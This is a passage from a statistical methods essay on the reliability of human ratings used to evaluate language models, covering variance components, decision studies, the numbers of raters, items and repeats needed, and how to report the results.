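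A pilot without repeats gives only the combined 700 for interaction and noise, so we can use it to predict the benefit of adding raters but not of adding repeats. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) bases its decision studies on essay scores from two human and seven AI raters, and similarly merges the residual into the highest-order interaction.

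### Three annotators and eight language models

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) ran a decision study on their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of each sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
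| Annotator | 29.1% |
| Item-by-annotator interaction | 22.9% |
| Item | 7.3% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

An "item" here is a sentence, not a model's response to it, so the interaction measures an annotator's tendency to rate all eight responses to a sentence unusually high or low. Interactions involving the models make up the remaining 8%. The models themselves are a fixed effect and don't appear in this breakdown. No annotator rated the same emojis twice, so the residual may include some of an annotator's stable taste as well as noise.

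The paper measures how reliably the average ratings rank the models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}.$$

Here s stands for the model (the "system"), r for the annotator and p for the sentence, and $n_r$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of annotators and sentences. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.012 between models and 0.068 for the model-by-annotator interaction. With three annotators and 290 sentences, G is 0.34.

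Adding sentences shrinks only the last two terms in the denominator. With three annotators, even unlimited sentences would bring G only to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.068/3), or 0.35, short of the conventional target of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 290 sentences would take 27 annotators, and reaching 0.9 would take 70.

The obstacle is the model-by-annotator interaction, which accounts for only about 3.5% of the variance in the breakdown but is still several times larger than the variance between models. The annotator share, though large at 29.1%, isn't an obstacle because every annotator rated every model, so differences in leniency cancel out and don't appear in the formula.

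Part of this interaction seems to come from different tastes in length. An extra emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 emojis per response. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only responses with equal numbers of emojis, the ranking changed substantially, and the model in sixth place moved to first.

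Even 27 annotators is probably too few. The calculation treats the observed variance between the models' averages as true variance, although some of it comes from the choice of annotators. By the paper's estimates, error alone would produce a variance of about 0.024 between the averages with three annotators, twice the observed value. The usual mean-squares estimate of the true variance between models is therefore negative. If the true variance were 0.006, half the value in the calculation, a G of 0.8 would take about 60 annotators, and if it were zero, no number would be enough.

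The paper warns that components estimated from three annotators are imprecise. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among annotators in general runs from about 0.4 to 4.8 points, and its upper end exceeds the width of the whole scale. The three annotators were all university-educated and of similar age, so they may not represent Bangla speakers in general. Three annotators are too few, and a pilot this small can't establish how many would be enough.

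### How many raters and items?

The study that tested variance components on faces, objects and colour grids also included 356,400 simulated datasets, in which 20 to 100 raters scored 10 to 60 images twice. In general, about 60 raters and 30 images gave reasonably precise estimates. Adding raters mainly improved the estimates of the rater and interaction components, while adding images mainly improved the estimate of the item component.

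In the real data with ten ratings per image, the estimates settled after about six ratings. These figures count the ratings that each rater gives to each image. A choice between two responses carries less information than a rating, so a study would probably need more choices than ratings.

Broukhim and colleagues estimated how many raters each response needs for a reliable average rating. Differences between responses accounted for 24% of the variance in individual ratings of text and 31% for speech. Averages over three or four raters had moderate reliability, and averages over about nine reached 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. Based on the same figures, text would need about 13 raters to reach 0.8. These estimates apply to a response's average rating, not to how many judgments a model needs from one person to learn that person's taste.

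### Spending 100 judgments per rater

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) shows that a study can include repeats with little extra work. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five actions they would want a robot to take, and they could choose several. The same 20 scenes appeared a second time for every participant, without being marked as repeats. The researchers calculated how often each person made the same decision about an action both times, and gave more consistent people more weight in the benchmark's overall scores.

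These weights don't discount careless participants much. People selected an average of 2.24 of the five actions. Someone who selected at random at that rate would still make the same decision about 51% of the time, and so would get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent participant. Someone who picked one action at random in each scene would make the same decision 68% of the time, so people who select few actions also tend to get more weight. The paper's description of the check doesn't include the consistency scores or the delay before the repeats. The scenes and actions also stayed the same, so the repeats can't be used to detect a habit of choosing by position.

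Setting aside 20 judgments for repeats lowers slope reliability more when each person makes only 100 judgments. The table uses Raj's PRISM estimates, a slope variance of 26.2 and a residual variance of 552, and assumes the reward scores have a variance of 1. The slope reliabilities use only the first judgment of each item. The last two columns show the standard error of the estimated noise variance as a percentage of its true value, assuming normal errors.

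| Different items | Repeats | Slope reliability | Error in one rater's noise estimate | Error in the average for 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.83 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 90 | 10 | 0.81 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.70 | 20% | 2.0% |

Twenty repeats reduce slope reliability from 0.83 to 0.79 at most. The full drop occurs if the residual is entirely stable taste, because the repeats then add nothing to the slope estimate. If the residual is entirely occasion noise, a repeat improves the estimate as much as a new item does, so including the repeats in the regression would restore the 0.83. The drop is somewhat larger for a feature that is hard to separate from length. If controlling for length leaves 36% of the feature's variance, reliability falls from 0.63 to 0.58.

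Twenty repeats from each of 100 raters measure the average noise precisely. An analyst could easily tell from them whether occasion noise accounts for all of the 552 or less than half of it, which the existing PRISM data can't show. Each individual rater's noise is measured much less precisely, with an error of 32%, so the analyst could identify an extremely careless rater but couldn't reliably rank the others by consistency.

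A reasonable allocation would give each rater 40 common items, repeats of 20 of those items, and 40 further items that differ between raters. With the variance components from the worked example, 100 raters judging 20 common items twice would estimate the interaction variance (150) with a standard error of about 16. The standard error of the item variance (200) would be about 65 with those 20 items alone and about 45 with all 40, so the common block should be larger than the set of repeats.

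In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, raters took an average of 79 seconds to judge a pair of text responses. At that pace, 100 judgments would take about 2.2 hours. Splitting the work over several days would limit fatigue and provide the necessary delay between repeated judgments of the same pair.

### What to report

A study that publishes a split should report how many raters, items and repeats it used, how much time passed between repeats, and whether the two responses swapped positions. It should report each variance component separately, in rating points or on the latent scale, because a single "between-rater share" may or may not include leniency. If the study estimates slopes, it should report their reliability for raters with little data and for raters with a lot, and the slope variance before and after removing nuisance variables.

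Each component needs an interval, which the analyst can get by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and estimating the components again. The analyst should resample whole raters with all their judgments, as Raj does with 4,000 draws for the prediction gains from PEBS. Resampling individual judgments would treat 100 judgments from one person as if they came from 100 people, and the intervals would usually be too narrow. If the conclusions are meant to apply to new items, the analyst should resample items as well.

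The same issue affects significance tests, so the report should state the unit of analysis, meaning what the test counts as an independent observation. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated sentences as the unit, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. When they treated the three annotators as the unit, none were. The first analysis shows that these annotators rated the models differently on average, while the second tests whether other annotators would do the same.

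Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of tracking who rated what, using simulations based on real safety and toxicity ratings. They compared a model whose answers matched the human ratings with a copy in which they randomly altered 30% of the answers. With 5,000 judgments from DICES, the safety dataset, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored which rater gave which judgment, and 0.045 when it kept each rater's judgments together. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a separate batch of 20 comments. Accounting for these batches raised the number of judgments needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.
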